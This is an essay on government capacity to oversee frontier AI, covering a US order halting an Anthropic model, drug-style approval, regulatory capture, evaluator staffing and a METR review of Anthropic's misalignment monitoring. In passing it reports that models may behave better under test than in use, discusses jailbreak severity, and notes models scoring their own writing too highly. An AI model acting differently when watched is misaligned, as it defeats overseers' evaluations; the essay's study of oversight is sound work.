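The order's stated aim was to keep the models from foreigners, but it also cut off Americans, including companies using Mythos to defend critical infrastructure. This happened only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. The government's ability to halt a domestic release in June therefore depended partly on a technical shortcoming at the company. If developers learn to verify nationality, an identical order would leave a dangerous model on sale to every American citizen.

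Enforcement was also easy, because Anthropic carried out the order itself and millions of users could see whether Fable was working. Officials would have found it harder to confirm that a developer had stopped using a model internally.

The United States still deserves some credit. The EU has far stronger powers on paper, but the American government took a leading model offline within hours, and other developers noticed. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to government-approved partners, according to Fortune (2026). Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they avoided the voluntary process.

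The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, adds that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that it amounted to "soft compliance", because a company cannot really refuse if the White House considers its model a security risk. In September six companies signed further promises on audits and internal controls, which the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls "morally binding". A developer that broke them would face no legal penalty.

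On the checklist, the federal government has shown that it can stop a release, but it has not shown that it could do so again if the developer went to court. It also has no standing authority to test a model. A single grade for legal capacity would hide these differences.

### Licensing AI models like drugs

Governments could replace improvised orders with a requirement for approval before release, as they do for medicines. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has spent much of his career studying the FDA, examine whether this could work. The paper defines approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product before it can take the next step, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may.

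The veto and the testing strengthen each other. Drug companies follow the regulator's rules for trials because only trials done that way will win approval, and they test more than they otherwise would because the regulator's bar is higher than their own. They also have a reason to keep the regulator's goodwill, since they earn more from new products than from old ones and even a very profitable company needs future approvals. Frontier AI developers are similar, since each new model tends to replace the last within months.

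Carpenter and Ezell identify several conditions that make drug approval workable. The regulator can say exactly what it is regulating, because a drug's molecule doesn't change. It knows which companies are developing drugs, and there are few enough of them to manage. It knows when trials are taking place because companies must register a drug before testing it on people. Insurers and doctors help keep unapproved products off the market. Researchers know many of the ways a drug can do harm, such as damaging the liver, and can use large trials to estimate how often each will occur.

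Frontier AI meets the condition about companies better than it meets the others. The main developers are well known, and the cost of training keeps their number small, although cheaper methods could let in many more. Regulators might still learn of an unreported training run from the companies that supply the computing power. A country that approved models strictly would also have to worry about countries with laxer rules.

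The regulated product is much harder to define. Developers and their customers can change what a model does by training it further or connecting it to other software, and it is unclear which changes should require a new approval. Mythos and Fable, for example, were the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards within three weeks of release. A regulator that approved only the underlying model would have missed the safeguards that distinguished Fable. If it had approved the whole product instead, it might have had to repeat the process each time a classifier changed.

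Unlike a failed drug left on a shelf, a model can also be dangerous before anyone asks to release it, because thieves can copy its weights and use them. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs or for the data centres where they take place.

Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are enforcement and the measurement of risk. Testers cannot put a probability on many of the harms AI might cause, and may not have imagined some of them. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour, to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which never included a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better under test than in use. The dispute over Fable centred on this kind of measurement. Both sides had Amazon's report, but there was no agreed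 scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one, which scores how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

Even drug regulators struggle to enforce their own conditions. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had promised 85 further studies and had completed 26 of them five years later.

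Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. The conditions for approving medicines developed gradually. In the United States, a 1906 law let officials inspect drugs and remove them after sale. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and from 1962 companies had to prove that their drugs worked. Registration, incident reports and standard tests could transfer to AI first, and experience with them might make approval feasible later. The American state laws look like the start of such a sequence. Carpenter and Ezell also think that weak rules in one place need not weaken rules elsewhere, since European drug regulation began laxer than American regulation and became stricter over time. They admit that a gradual approach has a serious weakness, because the worst AI harms could be hard to recover from and a government might not get the chance to learn from them.

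### Discretion and legal certainty

People who agreed that governments should sometimes block a model disagreed about the Fable controls. Their dispute is over how much freedom officials should have in using that power. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided that the process is set out in statute and is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The best argument for discretion is that legislators cannot describe in advance a danger nobody has seen. Amazon's jailbreak came to light within three days of Fable's release, much too fast for a new rule. Some evidence may be secret, and a published threshold tells developers exactly how to stay below it. Acting on weak evidence can also be reasonable when the possible harm is large. Suppose that a stoppage costs $500 million and the misuse officials fear would cost $100 billion. If *p* is the chance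 of that misuse and *r* is the share of the risk the stoppage would remove, stopping the model is worthwhile when

p × r × $100 billion > $500 million.

If the stoppage would remove the whole risk, a 0.5% chance of misuse (*p*) is enough to justify it. But if other models can do the same thing, the share of the risk it removes (*r*) might be only 0.05, and *p* would have to exceed 10%. This is why it mattered so much whether weaker models could match what Fable did in the Amazon report. If Anthropic's tests were right that they could, the order achieved very little even on the government's own reasoning.

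Supporters of legal certainty worry most about abuse. Anthropic had feuded publicly with the Pentagon for months over the limits it set on military use of its AI, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Nobody outside the government could tell whether the June order reflected a security judgment or a grudge, and an official acting in good faith would also have struggled to prove it. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evidence, the criteria for lifting the controls, and whether Commerce had compared Fable with other models (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

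The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes FDA-style approval for AI, argues that the result was a "licensing system in disguise" and in some ways worse than an open one. A real licensing agency must give technical reasons for its decisions and hear appeals, protections that developers did not have. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that developers also have little chance under the voluntary framework to contest a finding that their model is a covered frontier model, because the record is classified.

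Uncertainty can also weaken oversight. By the company's account, the government tested Fable, approved it and then shut it down three days after release. A developer that expects this has less reason to volunteer for testing. It may also hesitate to report a jailbreak in its own product if the report could get the whole service shut down.

A law can provide certainty for ordinary decisions and discretion for the first days of an emergency, where each is easier to justify. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data immediately, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The authority acted under existing law, published its reasons, and within two weeks listed what OpenAI had to change. ChatGPT returned about four weeks after the order, a longer absence than Fable's, but OpenAI knew what it had to do and other developers could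 read the conditions too. The dispute was over privacy rather than catastrophic risk, so it did not test how well officials can judge dangerous capabilities.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that private letters from Commerce have often come before public rules, as with semiconductor exports to China. Without broader AI safety rules, though, Commerce may have only more letters to use. Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on model releases, but that he did not equate more regulation with more security.

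Congress may settle the matter itself. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. That blocking power is the main one missing from the federal column of the checklist. The draft would also override state AI laws. If Congress did not replace the reporting duties in those laws, federal officials could stop a dangerous model but would have fewer ways to find out about one.

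## Assessing administrative capacity: expertise, organisation and independence

A power to block unsafe models is of little use unless officials can identify those models in time. That depends on administrative capacity, which political scientists have mostly measured by how a state hires its officials and how long they stay. These measures are sensible for a finance ministry, but a good AI testing body can score badly on them.

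### Examinations and careers

Weber argued that a state works better when officials are appointed on merit and can expect a long, predictable career. Rauch and Evans (1999), in *Bureaucratic Structure and Bureaucratic Performance in Less Developed Countries*, measured these features in 35 developing countries, using 126 completed questionnaires from country specialists. They asked about the most senior officials in each country's main economic agencies between 1970 and 1990, and sought facts, such as how many had entered by examination, rather than opinions about quality.

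Rauch and Evans combined the answers into three indices that run from 0 to 1. The one for merit is

MERIT = [(Q4 − 1)/3 + (Q5 − 1)/3] / 2.

Q4 is the share of senior officials who entered by examination, coded from 1 (under 30%) to 4 (over 90%). Q5 is the share of the remaining senior officials who have a degree, coded the same way. CAREER averages the answers to five questions about how few top posts go to political appointees, how many of those appointees are already civil servants, how often the agency promotes from within, how long officials stay, and how far a recruit can rise. SALARY averages the answers to two questions about how officials' pay compares with that of private managers and whether it has kept up with theirs.

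They then compared the indices with five ratings of officials' performance that commercial firms sell to investors. With national income held constant, a one-standard-deviation rise in MERIT was associated with an improvement of about a third of a standard deviation in one rating of corruption, and about half a standard deviation in ratings of bureaucratic quality and of delays. CAREER had slightly smaller effects and added nothing once MERIT was in the regression. SALARY had a clear effect only on delays. None of the three had a significant effect on the other two ratings.

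Researchers widely use the International Country Risk Guide's rating of bureaucratic quality. Bureaucracies score higher if they are free from political pressure, have the expertise to govern without interruptions in service, and have an established system of recruitment and training. The rating therefore partly measures the structure that Rauch and Evans were using to explain it. In the companion article *Bureaucracy and Growth*, Evans and Rauch (1999) also complain that the rating firms explain little about how they choose their consultants.

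That article combined ten answers into a "Weberianness Scale", which had a correlation of 0.67 with growth in income per head from 1970 to 1990. The scale had almost no correlation with income at the start of that period, so high scores did not simply reflect existing wealth. But allowing for the four East Asian "tigers" cut the standardised effect from about 0.6 to 0.25. Researchers who later tested the idea with data going back to 1789 concluded that such comparisons had greatly overstated the link with growth.

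The findings on corruption matter more for a regulator. In *The Merit of Meritocratization*, Dahlström, Lapuente and Teorell compared 52 countries and found less corruption in those that recruit officials on merit, after allowing for many other explanations. *On mechanisms of meritocratic recruitment* describes the benefits of merit recruitment as well established but the mechanisms as unsettled, with competence and impartiality as the main possibilities. An AI testing body can check an applicant's competence by reading their research, without an examination, but impartiality is harder to check, especially if the applicant owns shares in a developer.

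### Scoring a body of researchers

A hypothetical oversight body could employ some of the best evaluators in the world and still score no higher on Rauch and Evans's indices than a patronage-ridden ministry might. Nobody enters this body by examination, but nearly everyone has a degree, so it scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 for merit. Its researchers stay for about three years and seldom rise far. It fills senior posts from outside, and its head, the only political appointee, also comes from outside. It therefore scores (2/3 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.13 for careers. It pays less than half what industry pays and is falling further behind, so it scores 0 for salary.

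In *What Is Governance?*, Fukuyama (2013) doubts that all of Weber's conditions still apply. He thinks it unlikely that American government would improve if talented people from companies and universities could not serve in it temporarily. He also points out that selecting officials on merit does not ensure that they will update their skills as technology changes. Someone who left an AI developer last year probably knows more about current training methods than someone who joined the civil service ten years ago.

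Short service has drawbacks, though. An official who expects thirty years of promotions has a lot to lose by favouring a company, while a researcher who will be job-hunting in two years has a reason to please the handful of likely employers. Staff who leave also take knowledge with them, such as why a test was abandoned. A body can reduce both problems by giving permanent careers to the lawyers, managers and senior scientists who maintain its procedures, and shorter appointments to some of its researchers, with rules on shareholdings and a waiting period before they join a developer. An analyst should score the two groups separately, because long service is a good sign in the first but not necessarily in the second.

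### Fukuyama's four measures

Fukuyama divides measures of government quality into procedure, capacity, output and autonomy. Procedural measures assess whether officials are hired and promoted on merit. Capacity measures cover resources and the education and professionalism of staff. Output measures track results such as literacy or health. Autonomy is an agency's freedom to decide how to do its work.

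Francis Fukuyama's "What Is Governance?" rejects output measures of government quality because results depend on society as well as on the state. American research in the 1960s found that pupils' families and friends affected their learning much more than school spending did. Services are also hard to measure, and teachers judged by test scores teach to the test. Results also can't be separated from the methods used to achieve them, since a police state can reduce street crime by torturing suspects.

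The first objection applies strongly to AI, where a year without a disaster may be luck. But if we ignore results entirely, we cannot tell whether the other measures are any good. Fukuyama keeps results separate and treats them as something that the quality of the state should help to explain. Counting the work a body finishes, such as models tested before release, avoids part of the problem because that work depends less on society at large, though it still depends on developers' cooperation.

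Fukuyama's main proposal is that the quality of government rises with an agency's autonomy and then falls, in an upside-down U. An agency has less autonomy when politicians give it more numerous and detailed mandates. With no autonomy, it cannot adapt or use its judgment, and with complete autonomy it sets its own goals, as the German and Japanese armed forces did before the world wars. The best level of autonomy depends on the agency's capacity. Skilled professionals do best with a lot of freedom, while incompetent or corrupt officials need tight rules.

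### The test in Brazil

In *Calibrating autonomy*, Bersch and Fukuyama (2025) tested the curve on Brazilian federal agencies, using a 2018 survey of more than 3,200 officials and the personnel records that had shown such large differences between agencies. They divided autonomy into independence, which is freedom from politicians and their appointees, and discretion, which is freedom from detailed rules.

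The 2013 theory held for rules but not for political control. Discretion followed the predicted curve, with lower quality where there was too little or too much, and too much was especially harmful where capacity was low. Officials who thought their agency more independent also thought it worked better, and this relationship was roughly a straight line with no sign of a peak.

The evidence is suggestive at best, because the same people rated both autonomy and quality, and an official who is happy at work may rate both highly. Stanford CDDRL also links the result for independence to Brazil's coalition governments, in which many parties try to influence an agency at once. Creating an independent regulator may also not be enough. *Does quantity mean quality?*, which also used a survey of over 3,200 people in Brazil, found that the government's preference for strengthening regulatory agencies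 had not brought proportional gains in capacity and performance.

None of the three AI bodies has the independence of a central bank, and CAISI has also had two directors leave this year. The first lost the job within days of being hired in April, according to ABC News. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been acting director since.

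In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. They would answer to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whom Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited to co-manage the center six months earlier. The center's leaders would then have several superiors. Fukuyama illustrates the danger of conflicting mandates with Amtrak, which Congress expects to behave like a business while serving little-used rural routes. CAISSI faces a similar conflict under the plan to use the same new money to test American models for danger and promote American AI abroad.

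A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce and a desire to have the center's leaders closer to where decisions on AI are made. Others, according to ABC News, argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Staying at Commerce would not guarantee independence either, since former Commerce officials describe "micromanaging" under Lutnick in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026). The Brazilian findings give some reason to expect that closer political control would make the center's work worse, but they come from a very different government. A better test will be whether CAISI publishes results that embarrass the White House or a favoured company.

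### Ties to industry and reputation

How close a regulator should be to companies is a separate question from how independent it should be from politicians. Peter Evans's 1995 book *Embedded Autonomy* argues that officials promote industry best when they are cohesive enough to resist private interests and also have dense ties to business. His main example was South Korea, where officials chosen by hard examinations worked closely with the large business groups. Officials learned through these ties what companies could do, and their cohesion kept the companies from controlling them. Evans also noticed that success weakened the arrangement, because the companies that the state had built up came to need the state less.

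Evans's argument that officials need ties to industry to stay informed applies well to AI testing, since evaluators who never talk to developers will test for outdated dangers. But the bargain behind those ties applies poorly. Korean companies wanted cheap credit and protection that only the state could give, whereas a frontier developer can manage without the things it wants from AISI, such as expert testing and a good reputation. Evans was also explaining growth, an aim that officials and companies shared. Nobody knows how well such ties survive when officials have to give companies bad news.

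Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) explains how agencies gain freedom from politicians. He studied American departments between 1862 and 1928 and found that the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture won the freedom to start their own programmes. Both had shown they could do things nobody else could, and both had supporters in many different groups, including farmers, reformers and businesses. Politicians of both parties found it politically damaging to refuse them. The Interior Department, which lacked this reputation, did not gain the same freedom.

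By Carpenter's account, AISI has made a good start, since a parliamentary committee and several developers value its work. But developers are an awkward group to depend on, and AISI would be safer if insurers, hospitals, banks and the security services also relied on its findings and would complain if it stopped producing them. CAISI's silence is more damaging than it may look, because outsiders cannot respect work they do not see. OpenAI was among those asking for more money for the center. That may help its budget, but an agency whose most vocal supporter is a company it tests lacks the varied support that Carpenter describes.

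### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means a regulator coming to serve the industry it regulates. In 1971, George Stigler explained it by incentives. A few companies each gain a lot from favourable rules while the public's loss is thinly spread, so the companies do more to influence the regulator, through lobbying, donations and the prospect of jobs. Capture can also happen when officials depend on a company for information and come to see problems as it does. In 2014, James Kwak added "cultural capture", in which officials adopt the views of people they identify with, admire or meet every day. David Beim, a finance professor who interviewed staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009, found that supervisors had deferred to the banks, and one told him that capture had set in within three weeks.

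All three routes are open in AI. Developers are the obvious next employers for evaluators, they hold most of the information, and their staff come from the same laboratories as the evaluators. Two of AISI's early technical leaders, Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung, had worked at OpenAI.

There is little direct evidence of how much companies influence the bodies that oversee AI. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of how companies influence American policy. Fifteen mentioned companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned the management of information. These are impressions of policymaking in general, and they do not show that any testing body has changed a finding. In Europe, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that developers had better access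 than civil society to the people drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Developers did have special workshops, though they would also have to follow the code.

Who writes the tests can affect a regulator's independence. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law would have the center work with the companies it assesses to develop ways of measuring the gravest risks. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique from the Institute for Security + Technology, warns that a body which keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence by the most technically capable party involved. For binding rules, Khan proposes ordinary administrative law, with public consultation and a stated reason for each change. The DualChem benchmark that FedScoop described raises a related concern, because Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of the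 benchmark's maker, Scale AI, in 2025. Nothing suggests that Meta influenced the questions, but a public body should know who owns the companies that write its tests.

In a book they edited on preventing regulatory capture, Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for proving it. An accuser must say what the public interest required, and show that policy moved away from it and that the industry intended the shift and worked to bring it about. Nobody has proved capture by this standard at CAISI, AISI or the AI Office.

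Defenders of close contact with industry say that regulators have no other way to learn. Khan, who is wary of industry's role, accepts that an evaluation needs access to the model, the latest methods and people with developers' skills, and that the government currently has none of these. Even movement between regulators and industry can help. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private firms had generally been tougher enforcers than those who stayed, perhaps because they could demonstrate their skill by winning hard cases. The results were less reassuring for lawyers based in Washington.

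Other regulators have kept in contact with industry while limiting their dependence on it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant, but normally moves them after seven years at most. AI evaluators depend on developers mostly for access to models. An AISI evaluator who writes a harsh report has to consider whether the developer will hand over its next model. A legal right to test would remove that worry without reducing contact, so the lack of one is also a weakness in administrative capacity.

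### Staff, pay and turnover

The three bodies differ greatly in size. Outsiders have to infer CAISSI's from its budget.

| Body | Staff | Pay for technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | About a dozen technical staff, if it spends at AISI's rate | Federal limit of just under $200,000 for most posts |
| AISI | More than 100 technical staff | About £65,000 to £145,000 in 2025 advertisements |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers, economists and policy officers | Roughly €50,000 to €70,000 to start, before allowances |

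The AI Office's total headcount is not comparable with AISI's, because many of its staff work on promoting AI or on other parts of the AI Act.

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. That is almost eight times the top of AISI's salary range, before counting OpenAI's salaries. A few very large awards probably raise the average, so the typical gap is probably smaller. AISI has still recruited a strong staff, which suggests that interesting work and early access to models make up for some of the difference. Rauch and Evans's weak results for salary are consistent with this, though the officials they studied were not turning down offers this large.

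Slow hiring can reduce a body's capacity as much as low pay. Suppose that each evaluator stays two years, that the post is then empty for six months while the replacement gets a security clearance, and that a newcomer needs three months to become useful. Each post then provides 21 months of useful work in every 30, so a body with 24 posts has the work of about 17 people. If evaluators stayed four years, it would have the work of 20. Such delays are common in government. The American cybersecurity agency CISA, which was rebuilding after cuts in 2025, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

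### How many models a body can test

The number of evaluations a body can finish in a year is

evaluators × working weeks ÷ evaluator-weeks per evaluation.

Suppose a body has 12 evaluators in two teams of six, and a thorough evaluation takes one team four weeks, or 24 evaluator-weeks. If colleagues cover for holidays, the body can finish 12 × 52 ÷ 24 = 26 evaluations a year. That seems more than enough for 20 important releases a year, the figure used earlier to estimate costs.

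It would still miss many of them, because releases do not arrive at even intervals. The American voluntary framework gives officials up to 30 days with a model, so a four-week evaluation has to start almost at once. If both teams are busy when a model arrives, nobody tests it in time. For releases that arrive at random, a standard formula from the design of telephone exchanges gives the share that find both teams busy:

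(a²/2) / (1 + a + a²/2), where a = 20 × 4/52 ≈ 1.54.

Here *a* is the average number of evaluations that would be under way if the body could take every model. The answer is 32%. Adding teams helps, but it increases the time between evaluations.

| Evaluators | Models released untested | Time each team spends on evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 32% | 52% |
| 18 | 14% | 44% |
| 24 | 5% | 36% |

A body that tests nearly every model therefore needs staff who look idle to an auditor for much of the year. They can use the time to build new tests, as AISI's researchers do. The body would miss fewer models if developers gave advance notice, and more if rivals launched in the same week.

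Khan makes the same point about OpenAI's proposal. The proposal would require an evaluation by the center before release, but the center could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation was unfinished at the deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement binds only in proportion to the center's capacity. With 12 evaluators, in this example, it would bind for about two-thirds of releases. A developer could make the center more likely to miss the deadline by answering questions slowly or submitting a model at a busy time.

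A law could instead forbid release until the evaluation is complete, as drug laws do. Understaffing would then delay products rather than let them out untested, and developers would have a strong reason to lobby for more evaluators, or for quicker and shallower evaluations. Anthropic's rival proposal would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails its tests. That is a stronger power, but legislators would still have to specify what happens to a model whose tests are unfinished.

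### Using AI to test AI

Officials could also get more from each evaluator by automating the work. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) recommends automated evaluations that officials can run easily on each new system, and suggests treating similar models as a group to save effort. AISI took a step towards this in 2024 by releasing Inspect, free software for running evaluations.

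Suppose that AI could do 60% of an evaluation five times as fast, while people still had to choose what to test, investigate odd results and decide what they meant. An evaluation would take 4 × (0.4 + 0.6/5) = 2.08 weeks instead of four, and the share of models that the 12 evaluators missed would fall from 32% to 15%. Even if the automated part took no time, they would miss about 10%. But developers also use AI to build models. If that doubled releases to 40 a year, the evaluators would miss 33% even with the fivefold speed-up, slightly more than they missed without AI.

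Governments tend to adopt AI more slowly than companies. Their purchasing rules are long, their computer systems are old, and their departments store data in incompatible formats. Officials gain little if an experiment works and are blamed if it fails. Agencies need technical staff to choose and run AI tools, so those with the worst staff shortages can be the least able to use AI to relieve them. Work on biological or cyber threats may also require computers cleared for classified information, which often get the newest models late.

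The companies that sell the best AI tools are also the ones an oversight body oversees. A developer that could see officials' queries might learn what the tests contain. A model may also be biased when it judges its own work. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models could recognise their own writing and tended to score it above other text that people rated as equally good. Officials can avoid some of these problems by using one company's model to examine another's, or by running open-weight models on their own computers, where developers cannot see the queries. Open-weight models are some months behind the best models, so officials who use them give up some capability in exchange for independence.

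## Assessing informational capacity: knowing what developers are doing

Even a well-staffed testing body can examine only the models and records it knows about. Political scientists have measured informational capacity mainly by how well states count people, and rich states score highly on those measures. Yet in 2026 the American government heard from two AI companies that some of the cryptography protecting the internet was flawed.

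### Legibility

James Scott's 1998 book *Seeing Like a State* argues that officials can govern a society only to the degree that it is legible, meaning that its records are in a form they can read and compare. An early modern king might know that a village had fields but not who owned them or what they yielded, because villagers used local measures and often had no fixed surnames. States gradually imposed permanent surnames, standard units and cadasters, which are maps or registers of who owns each plot. A clerk in the capital could then compare a thousand villages without visiting any of them. Officials could use the same records to vaccinate children or to conscript men.

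Scott's best-known example of the harm comes from German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, foresters began replacing mixed woodland with rows of a single species to make timber easier to count and predict. The first crop did well. Later crops grew poorly, partly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile, neither of which they had tracked in their ledgers. AEI, an American think tank, quotes Scott's remark that some kinds of control "require a narrowing of vision", and applies the idea to technology platforms, which seem to have great insight into their users' lives. The state lacks comparable insight into AI developers. The companies hold detailed records of their models and customers, and officials see only a small part of these records.

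### What misreported ages reveal

Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang measured legibility using errors in the ages recorded in censuses. People who are unsure of their age tend to give a round number, so a census in a country with poor records finds too many people aged 30 and 40 and too few aged 31 and 39. Where the state registers births and issues documents, people are more likely to know their ages, and officials can check them. *The Art of Counting the Governed* (Lee and Zhang 2013) studied census accuracy alongside civil war and the presence of the state. *Legibility and the Informational Foundations of State Capacity* (Lee and Zhang 2017) used 370 censuses from 1960 to 2012.

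The main measure is the Myers index, which sorts people by the last digit of the age they report. If everyone reported correctly, each digit would have about 10% of the population. The index is

M = ½ × Σ |p_d − 10|,

where p_d is the percentage of people whose reported age ends in digit *d*, and the sum runs over the ten digits. Because a population usually has more people aged 30 than 39, the calculation first averages counts that start from ten different ages, so that no digit gains from coming first. The index runs from 0, when the digits are equally common, to 90, when everybody reports the same one.

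Suppose that after this correction a sample of 1,000 people has 180 whose ages end in 0, 140 whose ages end in 5, and 85 for each of the other eight digits. The percentages are 18, 14 and 8.5, so

M = ½ × (8 + 4 + 8 × 1.5) = 12.

At least 12% of these people reported an age with the wrong last digit. The true share could be higher, because some errors cancel out. If equal numbers of 31-year-olds say they are 32 and 32-year-olds say they are 31, the index doesn't change.

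Lee and Zhang found that states with more accurate age data collected more tax and provided more public goods. They argue that a state that can identify individuals can tell who has not paid, and that people are more willing to contribute if they expect others to have to. But economic historians use the same rounding of ages to measure numeracy. People who never learned arithmetic also give round numbers, and schooling is a public good, so the index partly reflects something it is supposed to predict.

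### Counting institutions

The other main measure is based on what a state has set up to collect information. *The Lay of the Land* (Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, 2019) records whether each of 85 states regularly held a reliable census, published statistical yearbooks, kept a civil register of births and deaths, kept a population register of residents, and had an agency to process statistics. The data start in 1789.

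They combined the five with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare candidates when some questions are harder than others. In its standard form, the probability that state *i* has institution *k* in year *t* is

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−a_k × (θ_it − b_k)]).

Here θ_it is the state's information capacity, b_k is how difficult the institution is to establish, and a_k is how sharply the institution separates strong states from weak ones. With a_k at 1.5, a state with a capacity of 1 has an 82% chance of having an institution of difficulty 0 and an 18% chance of having one of difficulty 2. Difficult institutions are therefore more useful than easy ones for estimating the capacity of states near the top of the scale.

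Brambor and colleagues mainly used the index to study what explains states' information capacity. They found that states tended to gain information capacity after extending the right to vote, but not after political competition increased. Research on taxation had found a different pattern, so the difference is some evidence that dimensions of state capacity develop in different ways.

Vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, in *No taxation without informational foundation*, compared countries and studied the histories of Argentina and Chile, and found that information capacity helped states develop the ability to tax. But *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), which examines the land survey that Napoleon began in France, argues that better records may have only local effects on revenue when politics is unstable. Officials in the capital may not get to use what officials in the provinces have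 learned.

### From millions of people to a few companies

Almost nothing in either measure can be applied directly to AI developers. The Myers index works because small errors in the ages that very many people report form a pattern. Five developers are too few to produce such a pattern, and a single false test result can't be detected from the last digits of reported numbers. A developer may also gain a great deal by describing a model as safe, while a household seldom gains much by misreporting an age. Facts about frontier models also go out of date much faster than census data, which can still be useful after ten years.

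The institutional index has a different fault. It barely distinguishes between rich states, because most have had nearly all five institutions for decades. Where it does find a difference, that difference may be irrelevant. Sweden, for example, has long had a national population register, while Britain and the United States have none, but that is no reason to think the Swedish government knows more about OpenAI.

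What does carry over from Lee and Zhang is the method of comparing a report with an expectation that the reporter does not control. They know that about a tenth of ages should end in each digit. An inspector can know roughly how much computing a developer's chips could have done. Suppose supplier records show that a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that they run at 40% of that speed for 90 days. Together they perform

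100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

If a developer reports one training run of 10²⁶ operations, and that run used only about a third of its computing, an inspector can ask what the rest was used for. It may have gone to running products for customers. Comparing reported training with total computing can reveal that a report is incomplete, but not whether the missing work produced anything dangerous.

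*Population Census, State Legibility, and Politics of Data in China* (2024) distinguishes the information a state collects from the distortion that occurs as officials report it upwards. In AI, much of this reporting happens inside the company. An employee sees a model misbehave, a manager decides how serious it was, and a lawyer decides what the public account will contain.

An analyst should ask separately whether officials receive the relevant information, whether they can check that it is true and complete, and whether they understand what it implies about danger, because a state can do well on one and badly on the others.

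### A risk report without its examples

In August 2026 Anthropic completed a *Risk Report* and published a redacted version. One part concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the internal version.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the report's conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version,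 they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An official who read only the public version would thus have viewed the monitoring too favourably, even if every sentence in that version was true. The review is better evidence about receiving information than about checking it, because Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal report. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed only minor wording and some points of method in response to Anthropic's comments.

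METR got much more access for a second assessment, which estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for just over eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. That is roughly 28 person-weeks on one question at one company. If a public body with 12 evaluators did the same at five developers twice a year, it would use about 44% of its evaluators' time.

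The extra access changed what the evaluators could say about Anthropic's claims. In its public report, Anthropic said AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures. The public wording was accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the number was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

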